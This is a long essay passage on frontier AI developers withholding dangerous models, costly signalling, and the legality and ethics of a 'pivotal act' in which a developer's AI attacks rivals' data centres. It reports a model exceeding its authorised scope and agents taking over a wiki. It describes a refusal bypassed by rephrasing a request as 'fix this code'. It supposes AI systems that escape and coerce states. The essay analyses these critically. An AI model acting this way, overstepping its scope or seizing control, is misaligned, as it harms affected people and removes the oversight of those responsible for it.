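The same worry applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a newspaper report that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The claim came from OpenAI's internal tests, so it is harder to check than the one about Mythos Preview. But it is also a much worse advertisement, because a bank that may want a model for its skill at finding flaws will not want one that ignores its instructions.

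Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). This is the weakest case, since a company may limit early access because it fears misuse, is short of chips, or wants a few trusted customers to find the faults first.

### Costly signals

Economists call an action a costly signal when it persuades people because someone with nothing to report would be unlikely to take it. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, an employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as weaker students find it harder to finish. Withholding a model can work the same way. Any company that does so gives up sales, but only a company with a dangerous model also avoids the lawsuits and damage that might follow a release.

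The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 20 percent of new models are dangerous. Developers withhold 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and they also withhold 30 percent of the harmless ones, since it costs them little and attracts attention. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a withheld model is dangerous is

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 43 percent.

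The announcement has more than doubled an outsider's belief that the model is dangerous, but the model is still more likely to be harmless. Suppose instead that withholding costs so much that developers do it with only 5 percent of harmless models. After the same announcement, the probability that the model is dangerous would be 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82 percent.

A good independent test can make a developer's claim of danger as believable as a high cost of withholding the model would. Suppose withholding costs the company little, so outsiders see a 43 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, a positive result raises that chance to about 87 percent. Outsiders who have the tester's report therefore have less need to guess at the company's motives.

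OpenAI gave up almost nothing by withholding the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, because it was still a non-profit with no product to sell, so the decision was weak evidence that it believed its own warning. The restrictions on Astra's cyber features also cost it fairly little, because it could still sell everything else the model did. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of the five decisions, since OpenAI lost a launch and had nothing flattering to announce in its place.

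Mythos Preview is harder to judge. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, promised partners up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. But the $100 million is the price Anthropic would have charged for the usage, which costs less to provide. After the free period, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic could also keep selling Claude Opus to other customers. And if a developer has too few chips to serve many more customers, it loses little by turning them away. The decision was a moderately costly signal, and the British tests deserve more weight than the sacrifice.

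### Marketing and regulatory capture

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" after the Mythos announcement. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real, but thought fear was an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a $100 million shelter to customers it chooses.

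Altman's comparison is unfair about the $100 million, which was free usage that Anthropic had promised to its partners. It is fairer about how the partners were selected, because Anthropic decided which companies could repair their software first and chose some of the largest in the world. By 2 June it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and on 6 October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualified. By early May, Altman's own company was giving its less restricted models only to vetted defenders, so he evidently did not think selective access was always a sales trick.

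A developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking will always be advertising it too, because attackers and defenders need much the same ability. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review a reported weakness in Fable, gave an example. Fable refused when researchers asked it to review some code for security problems, but it produced repairs when they asked it to "fix this code", which required finding the flaws. An attacker could use the same trick. Moussouris thought that any attempt to prevent it would only make the model worse for defenders, Kahn reports.

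A developer's claim of danger can be true even if it also advertises the model. Willison, who sells no AI models, thought the risks from Mythos Preview were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The developer's commercial motive matters most when nobody outside the company can test the claim.

David Sacks's charge that Anthropic pursues regulatory capture through fear-mongering is different, because it concerns what a company asks the government to do. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that he and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker, like Karpf, accepts that Amodei is sincere but sees a business advantage for Anthropic in his proposals, so evidence of sincerity doesn't answer Sacks's charge.

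Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's law for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, to spare start-ups the burden. This is a good answer for small companies but a weaker one for a large rival a few months behind, which would have to obey the same rules without having the lead.

Withholding a model without asking for any new rule is a poor way to capture a regulator. It gives rivals time to catch up and sell something similar, as OpenAI did within weeks. Sacks himself supported the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June and called the security issue serious, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. He can consistently think that Anthropic exaggerates in general and was right about one weakness, but then he, like everyone else, needs a way to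 tell its true warnings from the false ones.

Anthropic had a similar problem that month. In April it had stressed how far its model surpassed others, and in June it argued that rival models could already do what the researchers had got Fable to do. The two statements concern different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. But each suited the company at the time, so outsiders should give little weight to a developer's description of its own model unless that description goes against the developer's interests.

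### How much people trust the companies

Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and a similar share had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it well. Pew asked about responsibility in general, not about whether people believe a company that calls its own product dangerous. A person could distrust a tobacco company and still believe it when it admits that smoking kills.

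Olson describes distrust among investors, officials and business leaders, many of whom have interests of their own, and contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its preparations for what many expected to be the largest share sale in history. The critics also distrust the evaluators. They note that some safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models, and they object particularly to METR because of its ties to Anthropic. This matters because outsiders who distrust a developer must rely on whoever tests its models. A government institute like Britain's is less open to this complaint, although it still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

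### False alarms and suppressed alarms

The suspicions of marketing and capture all concern false alarms, in which a developer warns of a danger that doesn't exist. A developer can also keep quiet about a real danger. Critics have accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm over GPT-2 and of keeping quiet about the German wiki that its agents took over. The same commercial motive can lead to both, because a company gains when people think its models are powerful and loses when they think it can't control them.

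The invented figures from the earlier example show how the two failures are connected. In the last column, withholding is so costly that developers withhold only 60 percent of their dangerous models and release the rest.

| Out of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous | Withholding is cheap | Withholding is costly | Withholding is so costly that some developers hide dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models withheld | 18 | 18 | 12 |
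| Harmless models withheld | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that a withheld model is dangerous | 43% | 82% | 75% |
| Dangerous models released | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that a released model is dangerous | 3% | 3% | 10% |

An outsider who cares only about false alarms will be fairly happy with the last column, where three out of four warnings are true. But developers in that column release four times as many dangerous models as in the other two, all without warning. A high price makes warnings more believable, but it also gives companies a reason not to warn.

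When a company says its model is dangerous, others can test the claim, as the British institute did with Mythos Preview. If the company suppresses an alarm, outsiders have no claim to test and have to rely on reporting duties, audits or an employee who talks. A false alarm mostly harms customers, who go without a useful model for a while, and it makes the next true warning harder to believe. The people harmed by a suppressed alarm are those the model eventually hurts.

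If people ridicule an honest mistake like OpenAI's in 2019 as a publicity stunt, the next developer with doubtful evidence has another reason to keep it to itself. California's law sensibly forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which covers exaggeration as well as concealment, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

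## Whether necessity can justify private action outside the law

Suppose a developer's warning is true, outsiders believe it, and no government acts on it. The developer needs no legal defence for pausing its own work or withholding its own model. If it attacks a rival to remove the danger, it commits serious crimes, and its best argument is that necessity justified them. Judges and philosophers developed that argument long before AI, mostly for emergencies such as shipwrecks, blizzards and city fires.

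### What the defence requires

The best-known American version of the necessity defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* reproduces the main conditions. The defendant must have believed that breaking the law was necessary to avoid harm to himself or someone else. In addition:

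- The harm he was trying to avoid must be greater than the harm that the law he broke exists to prevent.
- No other law may already provide an exception or defence for that specific situation.
- The legislature must not have plainly shown that it wanted to exclude the defence.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Alder learns that its rival Birch is days away from finishing a model. Alder believes the model will escape and kill everyone, so it uses its own AI to break into Birch's data centre and destroy the chips. Prosecutors charge Alder's executives with computer intrusion and criminal damage.

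If the executives are sincere, they probably meet the requirement of belief. But they must have believed that the attack was necessary, not merely that Birch's model was dangerous. If they knew they could warn the police or Birch's own board in time, they could hardly have believed the attack was necessary.

The comparison of harms looks easy, since human extinction is worse than wrecked chips. According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury decides which harm is the lesser, whatever the defendant thought. But the condition concerns the harm the defendant was trying to avoid, so on the usual reading Alder's engineers could be honestly wrong about Birch's model and still have a defence. They don't need to have been certain either. Hawaii's statute, *§703-302 Choice of evils*, is close to the Code but also requires the harm to be imminent. The official *Commentary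 on §703-302* argues that if the law refuses the defence even when disaster is highly probable, the defence can never apply.

The last two conditions depend on the legislature. Congress has set up no procedure for halting a dangerous training run, so no special rule displaces the general defence. If it passed a law like the one Amodei outlined, under which an agency could block a model, a court might well conclude that the statute already covered the situation. A prosecutor could also argue that Congress has chosen to leave AI training legal. In 1993 the Kansas Supreme Court used a similar argument to reject the necessity defence of a woman who had blocked an abortion clinic, holding that necessity could not justify stopping other people from exercising a constitutional right. Nobody has an established constitutional right to train an AI, so Birch's case would be weaker than the clinic's.

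Section 3.02 also limits the defence for people who helped to cause the danger, which could include most participants in the AI race. Someone who was reckless or negligent in causing the danger, or in judging whether he had to act, loses the defence for some crimes but not others. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 17-A, §103. Competing Harms* makes plain that a reckless person loses it for any crime that prosecutors can prove by showing recklessness, and a negligent person loses it for any crime that requires only negligence.

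Suppose Alder had recklessly driven Birch into a race, and a technician died in the attack. Alder's executives could not plead necessity to manslaughter or property damage, because recklessness is enough for both crimes under the Code. They could still plead it to computer intrusion, which requires intent. It seems backwards that they would keep the defence for the crime they had planned most carefully.

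California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is stricter. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard instruction that judges read to juries, the defendant must prove that he acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one he avoided. He must also prove that he believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have agreed. The sixth element, which the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Sarnie* (2025) quotes, is that he did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A company that had raced Birch for years would struggle to prove the sixth element, and to show that releasing a very powerful AI into other people's computers was the smaller danger.

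Alder would also face federal charges, against which the defence is weaker still. Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have never enacted a necessity defence, and concludes that the Code's version is bad law almost everywhere, despite its prestige among academics. Federal judges have recognised the defence anyway, but in 2001 the Supreme Court called their authority to do so an open question. According to *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, guidance from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a defendant may put necessity to the jury only if his evidence, read as favourably as possible, supports every element. Alder's executives might therefore never get to argue it before a jury.

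### The lifeboat, the tax office and the burning house

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving four men in an open boat with two tins of turnips. On the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and already very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to the killing. The survivors ate Parker, and a passing ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that they would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that he would probably have died before them.

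The court still convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He objected that the rule the defendants wanted would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it, and that the strong would then choose the weak to die. The Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

Coleridge's question is awkward for Alder, which would judge the danger itself and would also gain commercially from its rival's ruin. But the case concerned killing an innocent boy, so it doesn't settle whether someone may destroy property to save lives. American courts have been more willing to consider that.

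Courts have been unsympathetic to protesters who plead necessity. In December 1989 about 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American aid to El Salvador and splashed fake blood around. In their case, *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled out the necessity defence for all "indirect" civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. The court gave three reasons. A lawful government policy can't count as a harm in itself. The protest would not end the war, because Congress would still have to act. And protesters always have a legal alternative, since they can petition Congress, even if they are unlikely to persuade it.

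The second reason would not apply to Alder, because destroying the chips would stop Birch without anyone else's help. The third would badly weaken Alder's defense. Advocates of a pivotal act think governments will not act in time, but the court in *Schoon* did not accept that a legal alternative stops being available because it will probably fail. A Washington State appeals court was more generous in a case closer to Alder's. Ken Ward shut a valve on an oil pipeline in the state in 2016 to protest about climate change, and in 2019 the court ruled that the trial judge should have let him argue necessity to the jury, though it did not rule that he was justified.

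Tort law, which deals with compensation, has the most helpful precedent. During a great fire in San Francisco on 24 December 1849, John Geary, the town's chief magistrate, had a house blown up to stop the flames. The owners, who had still been carrying out their goods, sued him. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) the California Supreme Court found for Geary, although the fire had passed over the ruins and kept burning. The court traced the right to destroy a house in a fire to natural rights that exist independently of government, so a neighbour could have done the same. Locke had only hinted at this conclusion in his example of the burning house.

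Alder could rely on *Surocco* for the principle that a private person who acts in good faith on an apparent necessity may be right to destroy property, even if the destruction doesn't help. But the court required him to show the necessity clearly, which is easy in a fire. The house would probably have burned down anyway, so its owners lost little in the explosion beyond the goods they might have saved. Birch, by contrast, would lose a working data centre and would deny that there was any emergency.

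### Why necessity gives no authority to plan

For years the Israeli security service, the Shin Bet, used physical force when it interrogated terrorism suspects. Interrogators violently shook people, tied them in painful positions and kept them awake. The state argued that these methods were lawful because the criminal code contained a necessity defence. It reasoned that because an interrogator who had to find a ticking bomb could plead necessity, the service could also authorise him in advance to use force.

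In September 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the necessity defence did not give interrogators the authority to use force. The court's president, Aharon Barak, was willing to assume that an interrogator who used force in a true ticking-bomb case might escape conviction. But he described necessity as a defence for someone who improvises in response to events he could not foresee, so an agency could not turn it into a standing power with instructions about when to shake a prisoner and for how long. A court might excuse someone for infringing another person's rights, but that did not mean he had permission to do it. If Israel wanted interrogators to have that power, parliament would have to grant it by statute, subject to the country's basic laws.

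On this reasoning, a plan for a pivotal act has no legal standing, even if the act might later be excusable. A developer that hires staff for the attack, builds the tools and decides which test result will trigger it is doing what the Shin Bet did, without even its public mandate. In the United States, an agreement to commit the attack could be a criminal conspiracy before anyone launched it.

The ruling is somewhat more favorable to a team that never planned a pivotal act but finds itself able to perform one. But it is hard to believe that anyone could disable every rival project in the world on short notice unless the AI did the planning. In that case, the team would be trusting its AI with exactly the judgment that the law requires of people.

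Barak's distinction has been hard to maintain in practice. After the ruling, the attorney general issued guidelines on when he would consider not prosecuting interrogators, and the service developed procedures for consulting senior officials before using force. The Supreme Court accepted such internal guidelines in 2017 and 2018. Human rights lawyers object that an exception with a consultation procedure is a policy. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to a company that wrote a "break glass" protocol and then claimed to have improvised.

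### The Stop AI trial

Protesters in San Francisco have already tried to plead necessity on the ground that AI may kill everyone. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's headquarters was closed, members of Stop AI chained its front doors and sat down in front of them. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Guido Reichstadter said before locking the chain that the protesters had "the right of necessity" to take non-violent action against an imminent threat to their lives.

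Three defendants admitted blocking the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and wanted a trial to publicise the danger of AI. One was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the danger. A judge had thrown out the subpoena in December.

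The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Prosecutors showed that police had told the group it could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified, and Kaufmyn's lawyer said that the judge dismissed one count on free-speech grounds. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail.

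It is less clear how much of the necessity argument the jury got to consider. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), which relied on other press reports, reports that the jurors were not convinced that the protester's fear justified breaking the law. Neither the District Attorney's announcement nor CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) mentions the defence.

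Jurors could have accepted all of Russell's testimony about AI and still convicted the defendant under California's test. She could have protested legally on the pavement, and a locked door on a closed office did not delay OpenAI's work. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary people think about the risk of extinction. Alder's attack, by contrast, would work, but it would also do far more damage and require far stronger proof.

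### The lesser evil

Someone can be morally right to break a law that a court rightly enforces, so the legal cases don't settle the ethical question. Most philosophers who believe in rights accept a lesser-evil justification, which permits infringing someone's rights to prevent a much greater harm to others. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the example of a hiker who gets caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but owes the owner compensation, because the owner still had a right to his furniture.

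The harm prevented usually has to be much greater than the harm done. Most people who accept that a freezing hiker may burn a stranger's chair for warmth would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save two others with his organs. The act must also be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work.

A risk of extinction severely strains this reasoning because the numbers are so large. Suppose an attack on Birch would kill 1,000 people and has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion. On average, it would save 8,000 lives, eight times as many as it would kill. If that were enough to justify the attack, anyone who could imagine how somebody's project might lead to extinction could justify almost any crime against them.

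A pivotal act also carries its own risk of extinction. If Alder thinks Birch's model has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, and that its own AI has a 5 percent chance of doing so once released onto Birch's computers, the attack increases the danger. Eight billion lives are at stake whether or not Alder attacks, so the decision depends on which risk is smaller. Yudkowsky's case passes this test because he thinks extinction is nearly certain without a pivotal act. But a developer that underestimates the danger of its own AI will be too inclined to act.

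### Who has the authority to decide

In *Justifications, Powers, and Authority* (2008), the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn argued that justification in criminal law depends on who has the authority to decide whether conduct is justified, not on weighing harms. A police officer who makes a reasonable arrest is justified even if the suspect turns out to be innocent, because the law gives the decision to her. The court checks whether she used her power properly, much as it would review a government agency's decision, and doesn't simply replace her judgment with its own.

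Thorburn argues that a private person who breaks the law in an emergency is standing in for an official who cannot be there. A passer-by who smashes a car window to rescue a baby from the heat, for example, decides on the public's behalf until the police arrive. This account fits *Surocco* rather well, and it explains why courts keep asking whether the defendant had a legal alternative, since the decision is not the private person's to make when an official is available.

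Alder might have had that authority for a few hours if it discovered at midnight that Birch's model was already copying itself across the internet and could not reach anyone in government. If Alder had spent a year preparing its plan, it would have had plenty of time to find an official. On Thorburn's view, the case for acting would be weaker still if Alder told the government and the government decided to do nothing, because an official with authority would have considered the matter and disagreed.

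Supporters of a pivotal act expect governments to refuse, so they find Thorburn's argument intolerable. It does seem odd to tell somebody who really could save humanity that the decision is not theirs. But the people who most need restraining are also sure they could save humanity, and nobody else can tell them apart from the person who is right. Accepting Thorburn's argument would do real harm if a government were badly wrong, but less than letting every confident company act for the public.

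Some scholars of emergency powers try to permit the act without making it lawful. Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a way to do this for officials in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). An official who believes that a catastrophe requires her to break the law may do so, provided she openly admits it. The public then decides whether to ratify her act. It can re-elect her, pardon her, or pass a statute that protects her from liability, as Parliament did with the Acts of Indemnity that Dicey described. It can also prosecute her. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea in 1810, when he wrote that a good officer must act at his own peril and "throw himself on the justice of his country".

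Gross thinks this protects the law better than stretching it to fit each crisis, since the rule against the act stays the same and breaking it sets no precedent for the next official. The risk of prison should also discourage officials from acting unless they are very sure. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus objects that a system that invites officials to step outside the law does not preserve the rule of law. Frightened voters may also ratify almost anything when the victims are foreigners or an unpopular minority.

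A company could copy part of this. Suppose some of Alder's AI agents escape into a hospital's computers overnight, and Alder breaks in to shut them down. The next morning it could tell the hospital and the police, hand over its records and accept whatever a prosecutor or jury decided. That would be much better than keeping quiet, but a company would have to confess sooner than OpenAI did over the Medicare breach.

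The proposal fits a pivotal act badly. An official already answers to the people who would ratify her decision, but nobody elected Alder's executives. The victims of an attack on every AI project in the world would live in many countries, and an American jury cannot ratify the destruction of a Chinese data centre on behalf of the Chinese. Ratification also has to be a free choice, and the public may not feel able to refuse to forgive a company that can disable any computer on Earth.

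### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were sincere, careful and concerned only with the public good, letting each of them decide alone would produce too many drastic acts. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally made a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but the most optimistic one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which decides the matter for everybody.

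Suppose an act would do harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 means no difference, but nobody knows this. Each party estimates the value with an error that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above 0. A party therefore acts by mistake only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time.

If five parties make errors independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent. So the chance that at least one acts is about 58 percent, although each is as careful as before.

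| Parties able to act alone | Chance that at least one carries out the harmful act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The calculation assumes that the parties make independent mistakes, but AI developers hire from the same universities and read the same papers. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more likely to act than one. That would weaken the curse, but their shared mistake would be just as harmful. The curse also disappears if only one developer has an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, which is how supporters usually imagine it. But Yudkowsky himself expected several other groups to catch up with the first within a couple of years.

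Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity," under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do so.

The first is for the parties to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, which should bring their estimates closer together and shrink the most extreme error. Developers would find this hard, because much of the evidence is a trade secret and competition law makes joint decisions risky. A party planning to attack the others would have an even stronger reason not to discuss it with them.

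Each party can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. A bidder who wins an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less. Similarly, a developer that finds itself the only one willing to act should suspect that it has made the largest error. In the example with five parties, each could refuse to act unless its estimate was above about 0.83 instead of 0. The chance that at least one of them carries out the harmful act would then fall from 58 percent back to 16 percent. Even with this higher threshold, if the act were good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still do it more than 98 percent of the time.

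This correction works in theory, where everyone is assumed to know how many parties there are and how large their errors tend to be. In practice, a developer that wanted to act could persuade itself that it had already allowed for the curse.

The third remedy is to defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote, or to an institution that decides for everyone. If five parties decide by majority vote, a harmful act goes ahead only if at least three overestimate its value at once, which happens about 3 percent of the time. A developer can defer without believing that the majority is right in this case, as long as it believes that following the majority produces better results overall. Obeying the law is a rough form of deferring to the group, with the advantage that the group already exists.

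Supporters of a pivotal act can also appeal to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company determines how soon dangerous AI is built, and somebody may have to stop that company. But Alder would be relying on its own estimate when it attacked, just as Birch did when it started training, so the curse counts against leaving either decision to one developer.

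## Whether a pivotal act would found a new political order

Several critics in the forum debates argued that whoever carried out a pivotal act would then have to govern the world to keep its result. If they are right, a jury that forgave the attack would not have judged the rule that followed, because courts judge whether somebody was right to do one thing at one moment.

### Why stopping rivals once is not enough

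Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer that attacked its rival Birch, instead uses its AI to melt every large GPU cluster in the world. One critic thought the public would call this terrorism, the police would arrest the team, and manufacturers would replace the chips so that everyone could carry on. He also thought AI safety would probably become a taboo subject.

Alder's ban would also have to grow. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary processors can do some of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers would study how Alder's machines recognised forbidden chips and design new ones to avoid detection. Alder would have to forbid more kinds of hardware and inspect more buildings, and a ban that began with the largest data centres could end up covering much of the world's computing.

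Yudkowsky replied that he had already accounted for this, since an act is pivotal only if its effects survive whatever existing states and interest groups do in response, including building chip factories in secret. His example was a swarm of tiny machines that melts GPU farms and then stops anyone from networking even two GPUs until somebody unlocks the ban. Another participant imagined Iceland doing this. It would have to prevent other countries from bombing its AI project and keep destroying new chips until humanity had worked out what to do next. If somebody bombed its servers or kidnapped its researchers, the act would have failed.

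This reply saves the definition by conceding the critics' main point. If the act has to survive the reaction of every state, Alder must be able to defeat or deter every state. Yudkowsky himself said that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things without much extra work. Alder could therefore coerce any government on any issue, even if Alder cared only about AI.

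One defender of pivotal acts thought the whole world might plausibly give way for ten years or so after an overwhelming display of force, though he would have preferred a plan that didn't rely on this. He also suggested that the AI could first move the team to a base on the Moon. That would protect the team from arrest, but the team would still be governing everyone on Earth if it enforced a rule on them.

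Critics who say that a pivotal act requires a world government are right about acts that work by prevention, which are the ones people usually have in mind. But the objection doesn't apply to every pivotal act. In the example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which is also in the definition on LessWrong, nobody has to stop anyone else. The researchers do about 27 years of thinking each day, and if they solve alignment they can publish the answer.

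### Who may make a constitution

Legal theorists distinguish constituent power, the power to create a constitution, from constituted powers, which officials hold under one. Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a French churchman, set out the distinction in *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet published in January 1789. The king had called the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, and the three orders were quarrelling over how it should vote. Sieyès argued that the Estates General couldn't settle the quarrel, because a body that exists under a constitution has no power to decide what the constitution is. He held that only the nation could decide, and that no earlier rule or procedure bound it.

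Sieyès defined a nation as a fairly large number of people who want to unite, and said he was describing a voluntary association, not domination. Since 26 million people couldn't meet in one place, he proposed that France's 40,000 parishes form districts and elect deputies, who would in turn choose "extraordinary representatives" for the provinces. These representatives would have a single task and a limited time. He would also have barred them from sitting in the assembly they designed, for fear they would give it too much power.

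Sieyès was much more generous about who could call the nation together. He thought that anyone able to help had both the right and the duty to do so, and that the king was well placed to call it together but could not decide the outcome. A developer that sees a danger could claim the same role by publishing its evidence and demanding that governments meet, but nothing in Sieyès would give it the right to impose the result.

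He was scathing about minorities that claimed to speak for everyone. The clergy and nobles numbered about 200,000 and wanted two-thirds of the votes, which he compared to saying that two and two make five. If Alder had 5,000 employees, they would make up less than one-millionth of the world's population.

According to Columbia College's *The French Revolution*, the commoners' representatives reconstituted the Estates General as a sovereign National Assembly on 17 June 1789. No law allowed them to do so, but they had been elected by the commoners, whereas Alder was not elected by anyone.

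### Two kinds of dictatorship

Schmitt drew on Sieyès in his 1921 book on dictatorship and summarised the book's argument in a short article, *Dictatorship* (1926). A commissarial dictator takes office as the constitution provides and may suspend parts of the law to deal with a war or a revolt. The purpose is to restore normal conditions, and the constitution remains in force. Such a dictator can have extensive powers. In the autumn of 1923 the German government used article 48 against the state of Saxony, where a military commander banned the parliament from meeting and a commissioner dismissed ministers.

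A sovereign dictator rules after the old legal order has gone and uses unlimited power to bring about a new one. Schmitt's usual example is a national assembly after a revolution, such as the one that governed Germany in 1919 until the Weimar constitution took effect. Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward, who translated Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (2014) into English, explain that the dictator's mandate now comes from the people's constituent power instead of from a ruler.

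A revolutionary party may seize the state in the name of the people's true will and promise to rule only until the people can choose freely, but the party itself decides when that time has come. Schmitt also classed this as sovereign dictatorship, whatever the party called it.

In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Carl Schmitt argued that a constitution is a people's fundamental decision about the form of its political life, made by exercising its constituent power. From this he concluded that officials may not use their constitutional powers to change the constitution's basic structure, even through the amendment procedure. As *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* explains, he thought doing so would usurp constituent power.

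### Force that makes law

In *Critique of Violence* (1921), the German critic Walter Benjamin distinguished law-founding violence, which sets up a legal order, from law-preserving violence, which maintains one. A victorious army founds law when it dictates the terms of peace, and a bailiff preserves law when he evicts a tenant. Benjamin thought the police blur the distinction, because they are supposed to enforce the law but often issue their own orders "for security reasons" where the law is unclear.

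Melting the world's GPUs would be law-founding violence if Alder then forbade anyone to build more. Every later raid on a hidden data centre would preserve the new law. Alder would also have to decide, as the police do, whether the ban covered a hospital's computer or a new kind of chip, and each decision would extend the ban a little.

Benjamin also explains why states would react so fiercely. He argued that states fear violence outside their control less for the harm it does than for its potential to establish a different legal order. Unlike an ordinary burglar at a data centre, Alder would challenge the state's right to make rules about data centres.

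The French philosopher Jacques Derrida discussed Benjamin's essay in *Force of Law*, first published in 1990. He argued that nobody can call the violence that founds a state legal or illegal at the time, because the law that would judge it doesn't exist yet. If the founders succeed, the new order supplies the courts, history books and ideas that make their violence look legitimate. If they fail, the old order's courts try them as criminals, and on this account that is the only case in which Alder's necessity defence would matter.

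That describes well how states come to be accepted, but it would be a poor guide to whether Alder was right. If the act succeeded, historians would be just as grateful whether the alarm had been true or false. Derrida himself didn't equate justice with the winners' law.

Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, argued in *On Revolution* (1963) that force alone cannot found anything lasting. Violence can free people from a ruler, but she thought a free political order also requires people to make promises to one another and act together. She compared the American Revolution with the French. The American colonists had governed themselves for generations in towns and assemblies, and those bodies sent the delegates who wrote the new constitutions. The French had destroyed or discredited most of their institutions, and they followed Sieyès and based everything on the nation's will,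 which anybody could claim to express. She wrote that Napoleon declared himself the constituent power.

One can object that many empires founded by conquest have lasted for centuries, and that the American republic itself rested on slavery and the conquest of Native Americans. Arendt's argument is stronger as a claim about freedom than about durability. For Alder, her argument means that the attack would at most make room for a new order, and people would still have to build the institutions to govern AI. That would be harder if the attack had destroyed trust between governments, or their trust in anyone who worked on AI safety.

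### Buying time and handing power back

Most defenders of a pivotal act don't want to rule the world. In the modest version, Alder stops dangerous AI development for, say, ten years and then gives up control. The table compares this with an indefinite ban.

| | Commissarial dictatorship | Sovereign dictatorship | Alder buys time | Alder enforces indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the ruler? | An office named in the constitution | The revolution; the ruler claims to act for the people | Nobody | Nobody |
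| What order does the ruler serve? | The existing one | One that doesn't exist yet | The existing one, except for AI | A new one with a ban at the top |
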